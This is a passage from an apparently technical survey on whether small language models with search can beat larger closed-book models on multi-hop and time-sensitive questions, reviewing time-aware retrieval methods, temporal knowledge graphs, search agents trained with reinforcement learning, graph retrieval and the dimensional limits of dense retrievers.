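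Nearly every model stayed within five points of that level, although all of them could repeat a birth year stated directly. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did clearly better, at about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage. The bridge entity here is a person, so the weakness isn't limited to years.

These models were trained only to predict text, and models of the same size with further training can do more. Balesni and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B, after instruction tuning, could sometimes combine facts in its prompt without writing out steps. But a small model that retrieves both facts may still fail to combine them this way, so it needs written steps or a second search as much as a large model does.

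### Long training as a remedy

Wang, Yue and colleagues showed in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) that a transformer can learn to combine facts stored in its weights. They kept training small models long after the models had memorized their training examples. Eventually the models answered new two-hop questions correctly, an effect known as grokking. Success depended on the number of two-hop training examples per single fact.

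The paper also reports a result that weakens the case for retrieval. A harder task involved comparing two entities whose attributes the model had to infer from many other facts. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the facts as text and did badly, even when they wrote out their reasoning or a retriever narrowed down the facts. The small grokked transformer, which had stored the same facts in its weights, got almost every answer right.

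So storing facts in a model's weights can work better than retrieving them from documents when an answer requires searching through many connected facts. Most questions in the multi-hop benchmarks don't require this, since each depends on a handful of passages. The two large models are also long out of date, and newer ones reason at much greater length. Grokking also takes many training examples. Zhang and colleagues used about seven composed examples for every fact that appeared in chains, and their standard model still couldn't use a fact as a second step if it had only seen that fact alone. Ordinary text is unlikely to contain seven such examples for each obscure fact.

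### What written steps restore

The main objection to this argument is that a large model can write out its steps before answering. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, GPT-4o combined facts it knew 92.8% of the time when it wrote out its steps, against 7.6% when it didn't, and the type of bridge entity made much less difference. Larger models also gained far more from writing steps than smaller ones did. Writing the steps down seems to matter, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet got only 6.1% right when the team told it to think step by step only internally and hinted at the bridge entity it should find.

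Writing out the intermediate step solves the layer problem because the model then processes the bridge entity as ordinary text, starting from the first layer. It can use the copy of the fact it learned for single-hop questions and doesn't need another copy in later layers. A search result that puts the bridge entity in the prompt has the same effect. The small model's advantage in composition therefore mostly disappears against a large model that reasons before answering, as the leading models now routinely do.

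Each step still has to be right. The 92.8% covers only questions for which GPT-4o knew both facts, so it excludes those where either fact was missing. Even when a model knows the facts, recall can fail in the middle of a chain. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote out its steps and still failed, 96% of the failures came from naming the wrong bridge entity. Each additional hop adds another chance of error. A step can also be true but too vague, as the year 1889 alone is in the Eiffel Tower question.

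## Finding evidence for the right date

Retrieval can help with both problems that dates cause for a closed-book model. A search engine can return a page published after the model's knowledge cutoff, and most pages contain dates, so the model can read when a fact was true instead of remembering it. But the page must cover the right period, and ordinary retrievers often miss such pages because they rank passages by topic.

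### Three directors-general

Hassani, Romero and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem in *TEMPS* with a question about who led the World Health Organization (WHO) between 2006 and 2017. The example below starts with a simpler question: who was its Director-General on 1 March 2010? In this example, the index has one passage about each of three successive elected Directors-General. The similarity scores are invented, but the dates are real.

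| Passage about | Similarity to the question | Term of office | In office on 1 March 2010? | Rank before filter | Rank after filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus | 0.86 | from 1 July 2017 | No | 1 | removed |
| Margaret Chan | 0.85 | 4 January 2007 to 30 June 2017 | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| Lee Jong-wook | 0.83 | 21 July 2003 to 22 May 2006 | No | 3 | removed |

All three passages name the same organization and the same post, so they score almost alike, and small differences in wording decide the order. A reader that sees only the top passage will answer Tedros. A time-aware system adds a few steps:

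1. It splits the question into its content ("who was Director-General of the WHO") and its date, *t*.
2. It retrieves passages that match the content.
3. It extracts a start date *s* and an end date *e* from each passage.
4. It keeps a passage only if *s* ≤ *t* < *e*.
5. It ranks the remaining passages by similarity.

The original question is harder because it covers a period. Lee was in office for the first months of 2006 and Tedros for the last months of 2017, so a filter that keeps every term that overlaps the period removes nobody. The system could instead rank the terms by how much of the period they cover. Chan's term covers 87%, Tedros's 4% and Lee's 3%.

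Missing end dates cause another difficulty. If a page from 2012 states that Chan "has been Director-General since 2007", a simple filter would accept it as evidence for 2020. The publication date solves this, because a page from 2012 is evidence about who held the post only up to 2012. *TimelyRAG* (2026) therefore records two dates for each clause of a document, the period it describes and the time it entered the index. The distance between the question's date and the period is zero if the date falls within the period, and otherwise grows with the gap to the nearer end. The system uses the date of entry when it can't find a reliable period.

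### How retrievers handle dates

Zhang and colleagues, who developed MRAG, measured how much retrievers rely on matching dates. They changed the dates or time expressions in questions from two existing sets, SituatedQA and TimeQA, so that the questions no longer repeated a date from the passage but kept the same answers. With a dense retriever and a strong reranker, the share of SituatedQA questions for which the top passage contained the answer fell from 85.8% to 54.7%.

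One question was which two teammates had hit the most home runs in a season as of 1988. The reranker's top passage mentioned 1988 but was about a father and son, Bobby and Barry Bonds. The correct passage described a record from 1961. When researchers varied the dates in a question and its evidence, every retriever they tested favored evidence with the same date as the question, even when the question used "before" or "after".

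*DeFuzzRAG* (Chen, Chen and Chen, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why retrievers don't automatically distinguish earlier dates from later ones. Standard similarity measures are symmetric, so the similarity of 1975 to 1980 equals that of 1980 to 1975. The paper proves that no rule based only on such scores can tell which of two dates came first. However, the proof covers only comparisons of bare dates. A retriever encodes a whole question, including the word "before", and could in principle learn to place "before 1975" close to 1960, so the proof doesn't rule out teaching a retriever this ability through training.

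### Rewarding closeness in time

An early remedy, TempRALM, adds a score for recency. Gade and Jetcheva (2024), in *It's About Time*, built it on a small version of Atlas whose reader has 770 million parameters. For a question asked at time *q* and a passage dated *d*, the time score is

τ = α / (q − d)

where α sets the weight. The system rescales τ to the same range as the semantic scores, adds the two, and excludes any passage dated after the question.

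The test used 50,000 short passages about Grand Slam tennis matches and 128 questions about the 2019 tournaments, such as who won the Australian Open women's final. When the questions were dated 2019, ordinary Atlas answered 76.9% correctly and TempRALM 77.8%. When the same questions were dated 2020, with the 2019 results still the latest, Atlas fell to 41.7% and TempRALM to 72.7%. Almost all of TempRALM's gain came from questions whose year didn't match the passage's.

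Tennis results suit this method because each passage gives the date of its event, and the latest event gives the answer. Questions about office-holders are harder. A biography of Lee published in 2009 would get a higher time score for March 2010 than a 2007 report of Chan's appointment. If the system treated 2010 as the question's date, it would also exclude a 2020 article that listed every Director-General with exact dates.

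Filtering passages by date seems to work better than favoring recent ones. In *Adaptive Temporal Retrieval for Time-Sensitive Question Answering*, Agarwal, Kumar and Kumar (2026) compared a recency ranker like TempRALM's with two date windows, one extending two years either side of the date in the question and one whose width depends on the question. On 500 TimeQA questions, the model's response contained the correct answer 23.4% of the time with the recency ranker, 27.0% with the fixed window and 29.6% with the adjustable window, though the difference between the two windows could be chance. On 193 questions about six people or organizations kept out of development, the adjustable window did clearly better than the fixed one, 76.2% against 68.4%.

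### Separating the topic from the date

MRAG follows the steps of the WHO example, with two changes. First, it works on sentences, because a passage often contains several dates and most are irrelevant to the question. Second, a language model condenses each of the top five passages into one sentence, since the relevant details may be spread over several. MRAG then multiplies each sentence's semantic score by a time score, which software calculates from the sentence's date and the question's constraint. A sentence therefore ranks low unless it fits both the topic and the date.

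MRAG placed a correct passage in the top five for 59.2% of SituatedQA questions and 74.3% of TimeQA questions, compared with 45.3% and 66.6% for the reranker described above. It takes about twice as much computation as ordinary retrieval. The next table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers from two sizes of Llama 3.1. When given no documents, the models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

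| Model | Documents | TimeQA questions | SituatedQA questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | None | 16.8 | 49.6 |
| 8 billion parameters | Ordinary retrieval | 44.0 | 60.0 |
| 8 billion parameters | MRAG | 49.2 | 65.8 |
| 70 billion parameters | None | 33.2 | 69.0 |

On TimeQA, the small model beat one almost nine times its size even with ordinary retrieval, but on SituatedQA it lost to the larger model even with MRAG. The main difference is that TimeQA asks mostly about little-known subjects and SituatedQA about popular ones. The documents came from a 2021 copy of Wikipedia, so the small model had no advantage from newer information. For well-documented facts, a large model that reasons can often work out the right date from memory. Time-aware retrieval adds about five points to the small model's score on each set, less than ordinary retrieval adds.

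### Vague dates

Many passages give only vague dates, such as "a few years after the war" or "the late 70s", which a date filter can't use. DeFuzzRAG retrieves five passages by similarity and uses a small language model to turn such phrases into years, with the question as context. For a question about the Second World War, "a few years after the war" becomes 1946 to 1949. The system then removes passages whose period doesn't overlap the question's and retrieves more if too few remain.

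Chen and colleagues use the example of a question about Cold War events before 1975. The filter removes passages about Ronald Reagan and the late 1970s, and keeps one about "peaceful coexistence" in the 1970s. It also keeps a passage comparing the Cold War with the Napoleonic era, because the model gave it a date range of 1799 to 1991, and a range that wide passes almost any overlap test.

DeFuzzRAG was tested on 1,000 Wikipedia passages whose dates GPT-4o had made vague. The score was the share of questions with at least one suitable passage in the top five. With Llama 2 7B interpreting the dates, DeFuzzRAG scored 77.7%, up from 67.1% for MPNet, the retriever it builds on. BGE, a stronger retriever, scored 74.3% without any filter, so DeFuzzRAG's advantage over the best baseline is only about three points. When a 1.1-billion-parameter model interpreted the dates, the score was 69.3%, barely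 above MPNet's, while the best seven-billion-parameter model matched GPT-4 at about 79%.

Some of the vague dates in the test were wrong. One rewritten passage placed Germany's invasion of June 1941 "around the mid-1940s". Some of the loss attributed to vague dates may therefore come from wrong dates.

### Teaching a retriever about periods

TEMPS adds a small network of 27 million parameters to an existing retriever. The network reads a passage together with its date, so that it can interpret phrases such as "last summer". Its training labels come from a formula that compares two periods. The formula replaces each period, from day *a* to day *b*, with a bell curve that has the same mean and variance:

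μ = (a + b + 1) / 2

σ² = (b − a + 1)² / 12

The score for a question's period (1) and a passage's period (2) is then

D = ln(σ₂ / σ₁) + [σ₁² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²] / (2σ₂²) − ½

score = 1 / (1 + D)

Unlike ordinary similarity, this score changes if the question's dates and the passage's dates are swapped. A question about a day in the middle of a year scores 0.16 against a passage about the whole year, but a question about the whole year scores almost zero against a passage about that day. This makes sense because a fact that held all year also held on that day, while a fact that held on that day may not have held all year.

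For the question about 1 March 2010, the formula gives Chan's term 0.11, Tedros's 0.05 (counting up to December 2026) and Lee's 0.04, so it ranks the right passage first. But it would give a passage about February 2010 a higher score, 0.18, even though that month ended the day before. The formula gives high scores to short periods near the date and lower scores to long periods that contain it, which is a drawback for questions about terms of office. The network learns to reproduce the order of these scores rather than their exact values, so it may have the same weakness.

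The final ranking combines the time score with the retriever's semantic score. Hassani and colleagues tested it on TimeQA and two other datasets: TS-Retriever, which contains passages that are similar in topic but differ in date, and TempReason, which requires date arithmetic. The table shows results for a small retriever called E5, measured by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct passage always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The last column shows results with the trained network replaced by SUTime, a program that finds dates by fixed rules.

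| Question set | E5 alone | E5 with TEMPS | E5 with SUTime |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeQA | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| TS-Retriever | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| TempReason | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The gain is large on TimeQA and small elsewhere, and fixed rules did better on TempReason. The gain on TimeQA also carried over to answers. Given the top five passages, a seven-billion-parameter reader answered 38.5% of questions exactly right with TEMPS and 29.2% without it. The team tuned the weight on the time score separately for each question set, with values from 0.3 to 0.8. A deployed system that receives all kinds of questions would need either a single weight for all of them or a way to choose between weights.

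### Searching dated facts directly

Another approach is to search a temporal knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as a triple with a time attached. An entry for Lionel Messi's membership of FC Barcelona therefore stays true even though he left in 2021.

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Plan of Knowledge*, combine such a graph with a planner, a retriever and a reader. GPT-4o turns the question into a plan of retrieving, sorting and reasoning steps. A small retriever, trained to reject facts with the wrong date, finds 20 candidates, and a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B answers. For a question about what happened before time *t_q*, a fact dated *t* gets the time score

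1 − (t_q − t) / max(t_q − t)

if it is earlier, and −100 if it isn't. The final score gives 80% of the weight to time and 20% to meaning.

On MultiTQ, a set of questions about political events from 2005 to 2015, the system answered 77.9% correctly, compared with 76.5% for the best earlier method. On two newer sets it more than doubled the earlier best, from 29.8% to 65.1% and from 26.5% to 60.2%, though the 26.5% came from a weak baseline that gave its reader only one fact. GPT-4o without any documents scored 10.2% on MultiTQ. GPT-4o also wrote the system's plans, so the full system's results don't come from a small model alone, but without the planner it still scored 71.3%.

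Huang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *TempTool-R1*, trained small models to query the graph themselves. The models can call three tools:

- One returns the time at which a given fact held.
- One finds the subject of a fact within a given period.
- One finds the object of a fact within a given period.

Software matches names to entries in the graph and applies the date filter. The models first learned from worked examples, then through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct tool calls in a sensible order. For example, a model must look up a date before searching for what came after it. The table gives the percentage correct on MultiTQ, where the best earlier method in this comparison scored 79.7%.

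| Model | No tools | Tools, no training | Tools and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.5 | 1.7 | 73.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.2 | 14.5 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.6 | 54.3 | 85.1 |

Even the smallest model did well after training, so answering questions about dates doesn't require a large network when the facts are already organized. But someone must first extract the facts and their dates, and on the open web the system has to find the dates itself. The builders of these question sets also generated the questions from the same kind of graph. On the two newer sets, the trained Qwen3-4B scored 51.7% and 47.5%, lower than Plan of Knowledge.

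### Where search-equipped models fail

Hu, Singh and colleagues, whose test of fast-changing facts was described earlier, also traced where models with web search go wrong. They collected 144 questions about such facts from three existing sets, including 49 from FreshQA and 64 from SealQA, whose creators revised each question until leading models failed, and ran 13 models on them with and without search. The results for five models, in percent, show how much the benefit of search varies.

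| Model | No search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 11.8 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.7 | 40.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.8 | 31.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0 | 64.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6 | 70.1 |

Search raised the eight-billion-parameter model's score by only four points, leaving it below the 235-billion-parameter model without search. Google's Gemma 4 31B gained only two points. Access to newer pages is therefore not enough for a small model to win on these questions. A poor search engine can even hurt a strong model. GPT-5.4 scored 36.1% with DuckDuckGo, well below its score without search.

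To find out why models failed, Hu and colleagues first checked whether a model's searches had returned the necessary evidence. If not, they judged whether the query or the search engine was at fault. They then reran the model with only the correct evidence. If it still failed, they called this an interpretation failure. If it succeeded, they put the other retrieved pages back and called any new failure distraction. A wrong answer could have more than one cause.

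They applied this to the two best models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the GPT-5.4 failures they reviewed, 88.9% involved a problem after retrieval and 27.8% a problem with the query or the search. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 100% and 23.1%. Distraction was the main cause. The percentages and significance tests are consistent with samples of only 18 and 26 failures, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the difference between the two kinds of problem is large. The analysis covered only frontier models with good search tools, so small models may fail differently.

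Like the models, the benchmark's reference answers were sometimes out of date. Of the reference answers that were wrong, 76% were wrong because the true answer had changed since they were written. A model can therefore lose points on fast-changing questions for giving the current answer.

In a second test, the team gave models a fixed set of documents that always included the correct evidence, then added misleading pages. Some were outdated, and others were recent but answered a slightly different question, such as one about the United States instead of the world. The hardest settings added old pages with new dates and pages with invented facts.

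| Documents in the prompt | GPT-5.4 mini | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct evidence only | 70.8 | 70.1 |
| Outdated pages added | 64.6 | 63.9 |
| Outdated and off-target pages added | 55.6 | 61.8 |
| Redated and invented pages added too | 43.1 | 43.1 |
| The same pages, with web addresses hidden | 34.0 | 34.7 |

Outdated pages alone did limited damage, because choosing the newest page usually gave the right answer. That shortcut fails when a newer page is off-target or has a false date, and a ranker that rewards recency, as TempRALM does, would fail in the same cases. Models also relied on date labels more than on content. Swapping the dates on outdated and correct pages lowered accuracy by 7.3 points.

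Asking the model to judge each document before answering helped against the redated and invented pages, raising GPT-5.4 mini from 43.1% to 57.6%, but it did not help with outdated pages alone. The team built the false pages with software, so real misinformation may be easier or harder to spot.

### What retrieval needs to get dates right

Retrieval can find evidence for the right date only if the source is current enough. Zhang and colleagues' copy of Wikipedia ends in December 2021, so no ranking method could use it to identify anyone who took office later. A live web search removes this limit but brings in the conflicting pages that misled GPT-5.4.

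The system must also work out the date, because the text may not give the one in the question. In 48% of the TempReason questions that name a year, the correct passage contained no year from the period in the question. The system then has to infer the period from other dates, the publication date or another page, such as one announcing a successor.

Finally, the reader model has to check that the date falls inside the term and that the page answers the question asked. Software can do much of the date comparison, as it does in MRAG and in the tools for knowledge graphs, which helps small models most. The reader model must still decide whether a page is about the right thing, and misjudging this was the most common mistake among the strongest models in Hu and colleagues' test.

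## Finding evidence for a chain of facts

Some questions name an event instead of a date. Answering "Who was US president when the Eiffel Tower opened?" takes one search to find the date and another to find who held office then. Search can break any chain of facts into single lookups like these. Whether this lets a small model beat a larger closed-book one depends on how reliable each lookup is, because one wrong step usually makes the final answer wrong.

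### One lookup at a time

The model starts with the part of the question that it can look up directly, reads the bridge entity from the result and writes it into its next query. For the Eiffel Tower question, the steps might be:

1. The model searches for "Eiffel Tower opening date".
2. The search engine returns a passage stating that workers finished the main structure in March 1889 and that the tower opened to the public on 15 May 1889.
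3. The model takes 15 May 1889 as the bridge and searches for "US president May 1889".
4. The search engine returns a passage that gives Benjamin Harrison's term as 4 March 1889 to 4 March 1893.
5. The model checks that 15 May 1889 falls within that term and answers "Benjamin Harrison".

The model only has to write two short queries, choose the right date from a passage that contains two dates, and compare that date with a term of office. Neither fact needs to be stored in its parameters.

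Jin and colleagues give an example from Search-R1, their seven-billion-parameter model trained to search. The model was asked for the birthplace of the singer behind a women's fragrance called Curious. It searched for the fragrance, found that it was Britney Spears's, searched for her birthplace and found McComb, Mississippi. It then ran an unnecessary third search, on McComb. A version trained to reason without search guessed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered "Houston".

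### Why one search often misses the second document

A search engine that receives the whole Eiffel Tower question will mostly return pages about the tower. The page about Harrison may not mention the tower, and the question contains neither his name nor the year 1889. The words "US president" don't help much, because they match pages about every president. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) explain that, in general, a model can write the second query only after reading the first passage, because that passage supplies the name the query needs.

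A single search can still work if one page contains both facts, or if the question names everything the system must look up. Otherwise, it may return passages that cover only part of the chain, which can be worse than none. This may be why the benefit of a single search varies so much. When Jin and colleagues gave a seven-billion-parameter model three passages from one search, its score rose from 18.3% to 29.9% on HotpotQA but fell from 25.0% to 23.5% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. For a 14-billion-parameter model, one search lowered the 2WikiMultiHopQA score from 25.3% to 16.0%.

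### Splitting the question

Not every question with several parts is a chain. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *HANRAG*, separate questions whose parts are independent, such as when the swimmer Michael Phelps was born and when he retired, from questions in which each part depends on the one before. A system can look up independent parts at the same time. For a chain, it has to write each sub-question from the earlier ones and their answers:

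qᵢ = Refine(Q, q₁, a₁, …, qᵢ₋₁, aᵢ₋₁)

Here Q is the original question, qᵢ is the sub-question for step i, and aᵢ is the answer the model found for it.

Many questions combine the two. The earlier question about *La La Land* and *Tenet* takes four searches but only two rounds, because a system can look up both directors at once and then both birth dates. Arity therefore determines how many searches a question needs, and the length of the chain determines how many rounds they take.

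Splitting a question can fail in several ways. If a system treats the steps of a chain as independent, its second query lacks the name that the first step should supply. Sun and colleagues also criticize systems that search with the original question in every round, which makes it hard to find passages for a particular step. A model may also stop searching too early.

*Processing Queries with Complex Information Needs*, by Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald, reports what looks like early stopping by Search-R1, a system that chooses its searches as it goes. In the 2025 edition of TREC, a yearly evaluation of search technology, Search-R1 averaged 3.82 searches per question and fully covered 15.1% of the essential points. The team's other entry, in which GPT-4o-mini split each question in advance and an eight-billion-parameter model answered the parts separately, averaged 9.71 searches and covered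 30.7%. Both were below the median entry, which covered 36.3%.

These results show that a model that chooses its own searches can leave parts of a question unanswered. They aren't evidence that planning in advance is better for chains. The questions were paragraphs of about 45 words that asked about several aspects of a topic, which suits a fixed list of sub-questions, and Search-R1 had learned to give short answers. Assessors had also scored only 22 of the 105 questions.

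### The arithmetic of a chain

As before, a closed-book model that writes out its steps and recalls each fact with probability *p* completes a chain of *k* independent hops with probability *p*^*k*. A model with search can fail in two ways at each hop. It must find a passage containing the fact, with probability *r*, which includes writing a good query. It must then read the fact correctly, with probability *g*. Its chance of completing the chain is

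(*r* · *g*)^*k*

The table gives these probabilities for a searching model with *r* = *g* = 0.9 and for two closed-book models. The stronger closed-book model has *p* = 0.88, which is about the rate at which frontier reasoning models recall well-known facts they have stored.

| Hops | Closed-book, *p* = 0.6 | With search, *r* = *g* = 0.9 | Closed-book, *p* = 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
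| 2 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.60 |

The searching model is more likely to be right than the closed-book model at every chain length if *r* · *g* is greater than *p*, and less likely if it is smaller. The ratio of their chances of being right is (*rg*/*p*)^*k*, so either model's advantage compounds with each hop. The searching model is 1.35 times as likely to be right as the weaker closed-book model at one hop and 3.3 times as likely at four. It trails the stronger one by seven percentage points at one hop and 15 at three.

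Unlike the ratio, the lead in percentage points over the weaker model is widest at three hops, at about 31 points, and then shrinks as both models' accuracy approaches zero. On very long chains, a small model with search could be several times as likely to be right and still be wrong most of the time.

### When hops are not independent

Facts in the same chain tend to be similarly obscure, which helps the closed-book model. Suppose it recalls 90% of the facts in half of the questions and 30% in the other half, for an average of 60%. It then answers 45% of two-hop questions and 38% of three-hop questions correctly, compared with 36% and 22% if its recall were 60% on every question. Search success also varies with the subject, but probably less, because a system needs to find only one good page.

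The searching model can also improve its chances by trying again after a failed search. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9 and the model notices when one fails, two attempts raise *r* to 0.99 and the chance of completing three hops from 0.53 to 0.71. In practice, a second attempt may fail for the same reason as the first, and the model may not notice that a passage is about the wrong person.

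Later hops may also be harder than early ones, because each search adds text to the prompt. Sun and colleagues call this noise accumulation, and their system removes irrelevant passages before each step. Retrieving more text per search doesn't always help. When Jin and colleagues trained Search-R1 with one, three or five passages per search, its average scores were 37.5%, 43.1% and 40.0%, respectively.

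Finally, both kinds of model can reach a right answer by guessing or taking shortcuts, without a complete chain, so they score higher than the formulas predict.

Measured scores only partly support the idea that the advantage compounds. Jin and colleagues also trained a 14-billion-parameter model to reason without search. Search-R1, at half the size, scored on average 1.25 times as high as that model on their three single-fact sets. The formula predicts a larger ratio on multi-hop questions, but the ratio on the four multi-hop sets was 1.17, or 1.35 without Bamboogle, the small set on which larger closed-book models keep winning. This is a rough check because the sets ask about different facts, but it gives no reason to expect a small model's lead to grow reliably with each hop.

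### Teaching a small model to search in steps

In 2022, Press and colleagues introduced self-ask, a prompt that makes a model write follow-up questions and answer each one before the main question. A search engine can answer the follow-up questions. The same year, Trivedi and colleagues introduced IRCoT, which uses each new sentence of the model's reasoning as the next search query. Both methods rely on examples in the prompt and leave the model's weights unchanged.

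Other systems fine-tuned models on examples of good searches. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) notes that such examples are hard to produce in large numbers. Reinforcement learning doesn't need them because it scores only the final answer. Search-R1 uses this approach, as does the method in *ReSearch* (2025), which gives the model no reasoning steps to imitate.

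Jin and colleagues' results show how much the training matters. All the models are from the Qwen2.5 family, and the search system returns passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers.

| Model and method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, no search | 18.3 | 25.0 | 3.1 | 12.0 |
| 7B, one search | 29.9 | 23.5 | 5.8 | 20.8 |
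| 7B, IRCoT prompt | 13.3 | 14.9 | 7.2 | 22.4 |
| 7B, trained to search (Search-R1) | 43.3 | 38.2 | 19.6 | 43.2 |
| 14B, trained to reason, no search | 30.6 | 32.6 | 11.7 | 48.8 |

With the IRCoT prompt, which allowed several searches, the seven-billion-parameter model did worse on two of the four sets than it did without search. After training, the same model beat the 14-billion-parameter closed-book model on three sets. Searching step by step is therefore a skill that a small model may lack at first, even when it has a search tool. QueryLM may also lack this skill, since its multi-hop scores were weak even though Ponkshe and colleagues allowed it two searches per question.

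Prompting did better in the FutureMind tests, where a seven-billion-parameter model with no further training did well on 2WikiMultiHopQA by searching as it reasoned. However, the model searched Google instead of an old copy of Wikipedia, and a language model judged its answers, which is more lenient than exact matching.

Training also works on smaller models. Jayadas and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has 800 million parameters, on MuSiQue questions alone. Its average exact-match score on seven question sets rose from 9.2% to 35.2% in the best run. Each full run cost about $120 to $140 in rented computing. Earlier researchers had found reinforcement learning too unstable at this size without help from a larger teacher model.

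The choice of reward made a difference. The training method, GRPO, samples several attempts at each question (five in this study) and adjusts the model according to how their rewards differ:

Aᵢ = (rewardᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If the reward counts only exact matches and all five attempts at a question are wrong, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. This often happens with small models. Rewards that gave partial credit for overlapping words worked better in every comparison at the same training length, even when the final test counted only exact matches.

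The 0.8-billion-parameter model averaged 35.2%, almost the same as the 35.7% that the 14-billion-parameter closed-book model averaged on the same seven sets in the earlier study. The comparison favors the small model, because that model comes from a newer family and the team used the test questions to choose its best training checkpoint. Three of the seven sets also contain single-fact questions, so the average doesn't show that the small model is as good as the larger one at questions that need a chain of facts.

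### Following links in a graph

Another approach does part of the chaining before anyone asks a question. *HippoRAG* (2024) describes a system in which a language model reads every passage in a collection and extracts facts as triples. The triples form a graph, with names as nodes and relations as links. To answer a question, the system finds the nodes that match it and spreads a score outward from them with an algorithm called Personalized PageRank:

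x = α·s + (1 − α)·M·x

Here x is the list of final scores, s puts all the starting weight on the matching nodes, M passes each node's score to its neighbors, and α sets how strongly the score returns to the starting nodes. The system then retrieves the passages with the highest-scoring nodes.

For the question about when Radiohead's singer was born, the score would spread from "Radiohead" to "Thom Yorke" and on to the passage with his date of birth, so one search can cover two hops even though the question doesn't name Yorke. *From RAG to Memory* (2025) presents a successor, HippoRAG 2, which makes more use of the passages and calls a language model while answering. The paper reports better results than standard retrieval on factual questions and on questions that require linking facts or making sense of long texts.

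Dates make poor links in such a graph. The Eiffel Tower connects to 15 May 1889, while Harrison's term connects to 4 March 1889 and 4 March 1893. No node joins them, because the tower's date falls between the other two and matches neither. If the system stored only years, the node "1889" would join the tower to Harrison, but also to Cleveland. Graph search therefore works better for chains linked by people and places than for chains linked by dates.

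Building the graph also requires running a language model over the whole collection. Zarrinkia's master's thesis, *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG* (2026), did this for about $1 per question set with an eight-billion-parameter model, but each collection held at most 10,000 paragraphs. The open web is far larger and changes constantly.

### Writing a database query

If the facts are already in a database such as Wikidata, a small model can translate the question into one query in a language such as SPARQL. For the Eiffel Tower question, the query would have this structure:

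- (Eiffel Tower, opening date, *d*)
- (*person*, US president, *start*, *end*)
- *start* ≤ *d* < *end*

The database fills in *d*, finds the person whose term contains it and returns Harrison. The model can't miscopy the bridge entity because it never handles it. The database also makes the date comparison that a graph search would miss. In principle, a longer chain only adds lines to the query.

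The model still has to choose the right database entries and relations. Wikidata has separate relations for when something began to exist and when it officially opened, and a query with the wrong one can return the wrong date without any sign of error. Splitting the work into finding the entries, matching the relations and then writing the query, for example, gives a small model easier tasks. But a query can't retrieve a fact that isn't in the database, and many obscure or recent facts appear only in ordinary text.

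### How many sets of documents can a vector return?

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that the fixed length of a dense retriever's vectors, its lists of numbers, limits which sets of documents it can return. Suppose that for every possible set of *k* documents out of *n*, some query must score all *k* above the rest by a gap of at least 2γ. The number of dimensions *d* must then satisfy

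*d* ≥ ln C(*n*, *k*) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of possible sets. Each set needs its own query vector. Any two of these vectors must be at least 2γ apart, because they rank some pair of documents in opposite orders. A space with *d* dimensions has room for only a limited number of vectors that far apart.

This bound matters much less for chains of facts than for large sets of documents, because a two-hop question usually needs only two documents. With a gap of 0.2, a retriever needs at least 17 dimensions to be able to return any pair out of a billion documents, and most retrievers have hundreds or thousands. Returning any 1,000 documents out of a million takes at least 3,296 dimensions, while web-scale search typically uses fewer than 1,000.

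The bound is a minimum, and Weller and colleagues needed more dimensions when they adjusted the vectors directly to fit every pair. They estimated that 1,024 dimensions would stop being enough at about four million documents. However, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues later proved in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) that a number of dimensions proportional to *k* · log(*n*/*k*) is enough for the largest possible gap, up to a constant factor. They also found that a different training objective succeeded with far fewer dimensions. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (2026) cites a result that 2*k* dimensions are enough if no minimum gap is required. That means four dimensions for a pair, although scores that close would be too fragile for practical use.

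Real retrievers do much worse than these limits allow. Weller and colleagues wrote 50,000 short descriptions of what people like and 1,000 questions such as "Who likes apples?", each with two correct documents. The best dense retrievers found less than about 20% of the correct documents in their top 100 results, while BM25, which matches words, was almost perfect. Only 46 of the documents were correct for any question, and 12 dimensions are enough to represent every pair of them. The retrievers had up to 4,096 dimensions, so a lack of dimensions can't explain the failure.

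In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause by keeping the document vectors fixed and using the known answers to calculate a good query vector for each question. On nearly all of 20 question sets, these query vectors found at least 95% of the correct documents. Real query encoders rarely found more than 50%, and often less than 25%. The document vectors were usable, but the encoders couldn't turn a question into a vector that retrieved the correct documents.

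Searching step by step also lets the model write queries that are easier to match. "Who was president when the Eiffel Tower opened?" is hard to embed near a page about Benjamin Harrison, whereas "Benjamin Harrison term of office" is easy. The model can write the easier query once it knows the bridge entity, Harrison. Exact names also suit BM25, which matches words and lost almost 90% of its score when Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the documents with synonyms.

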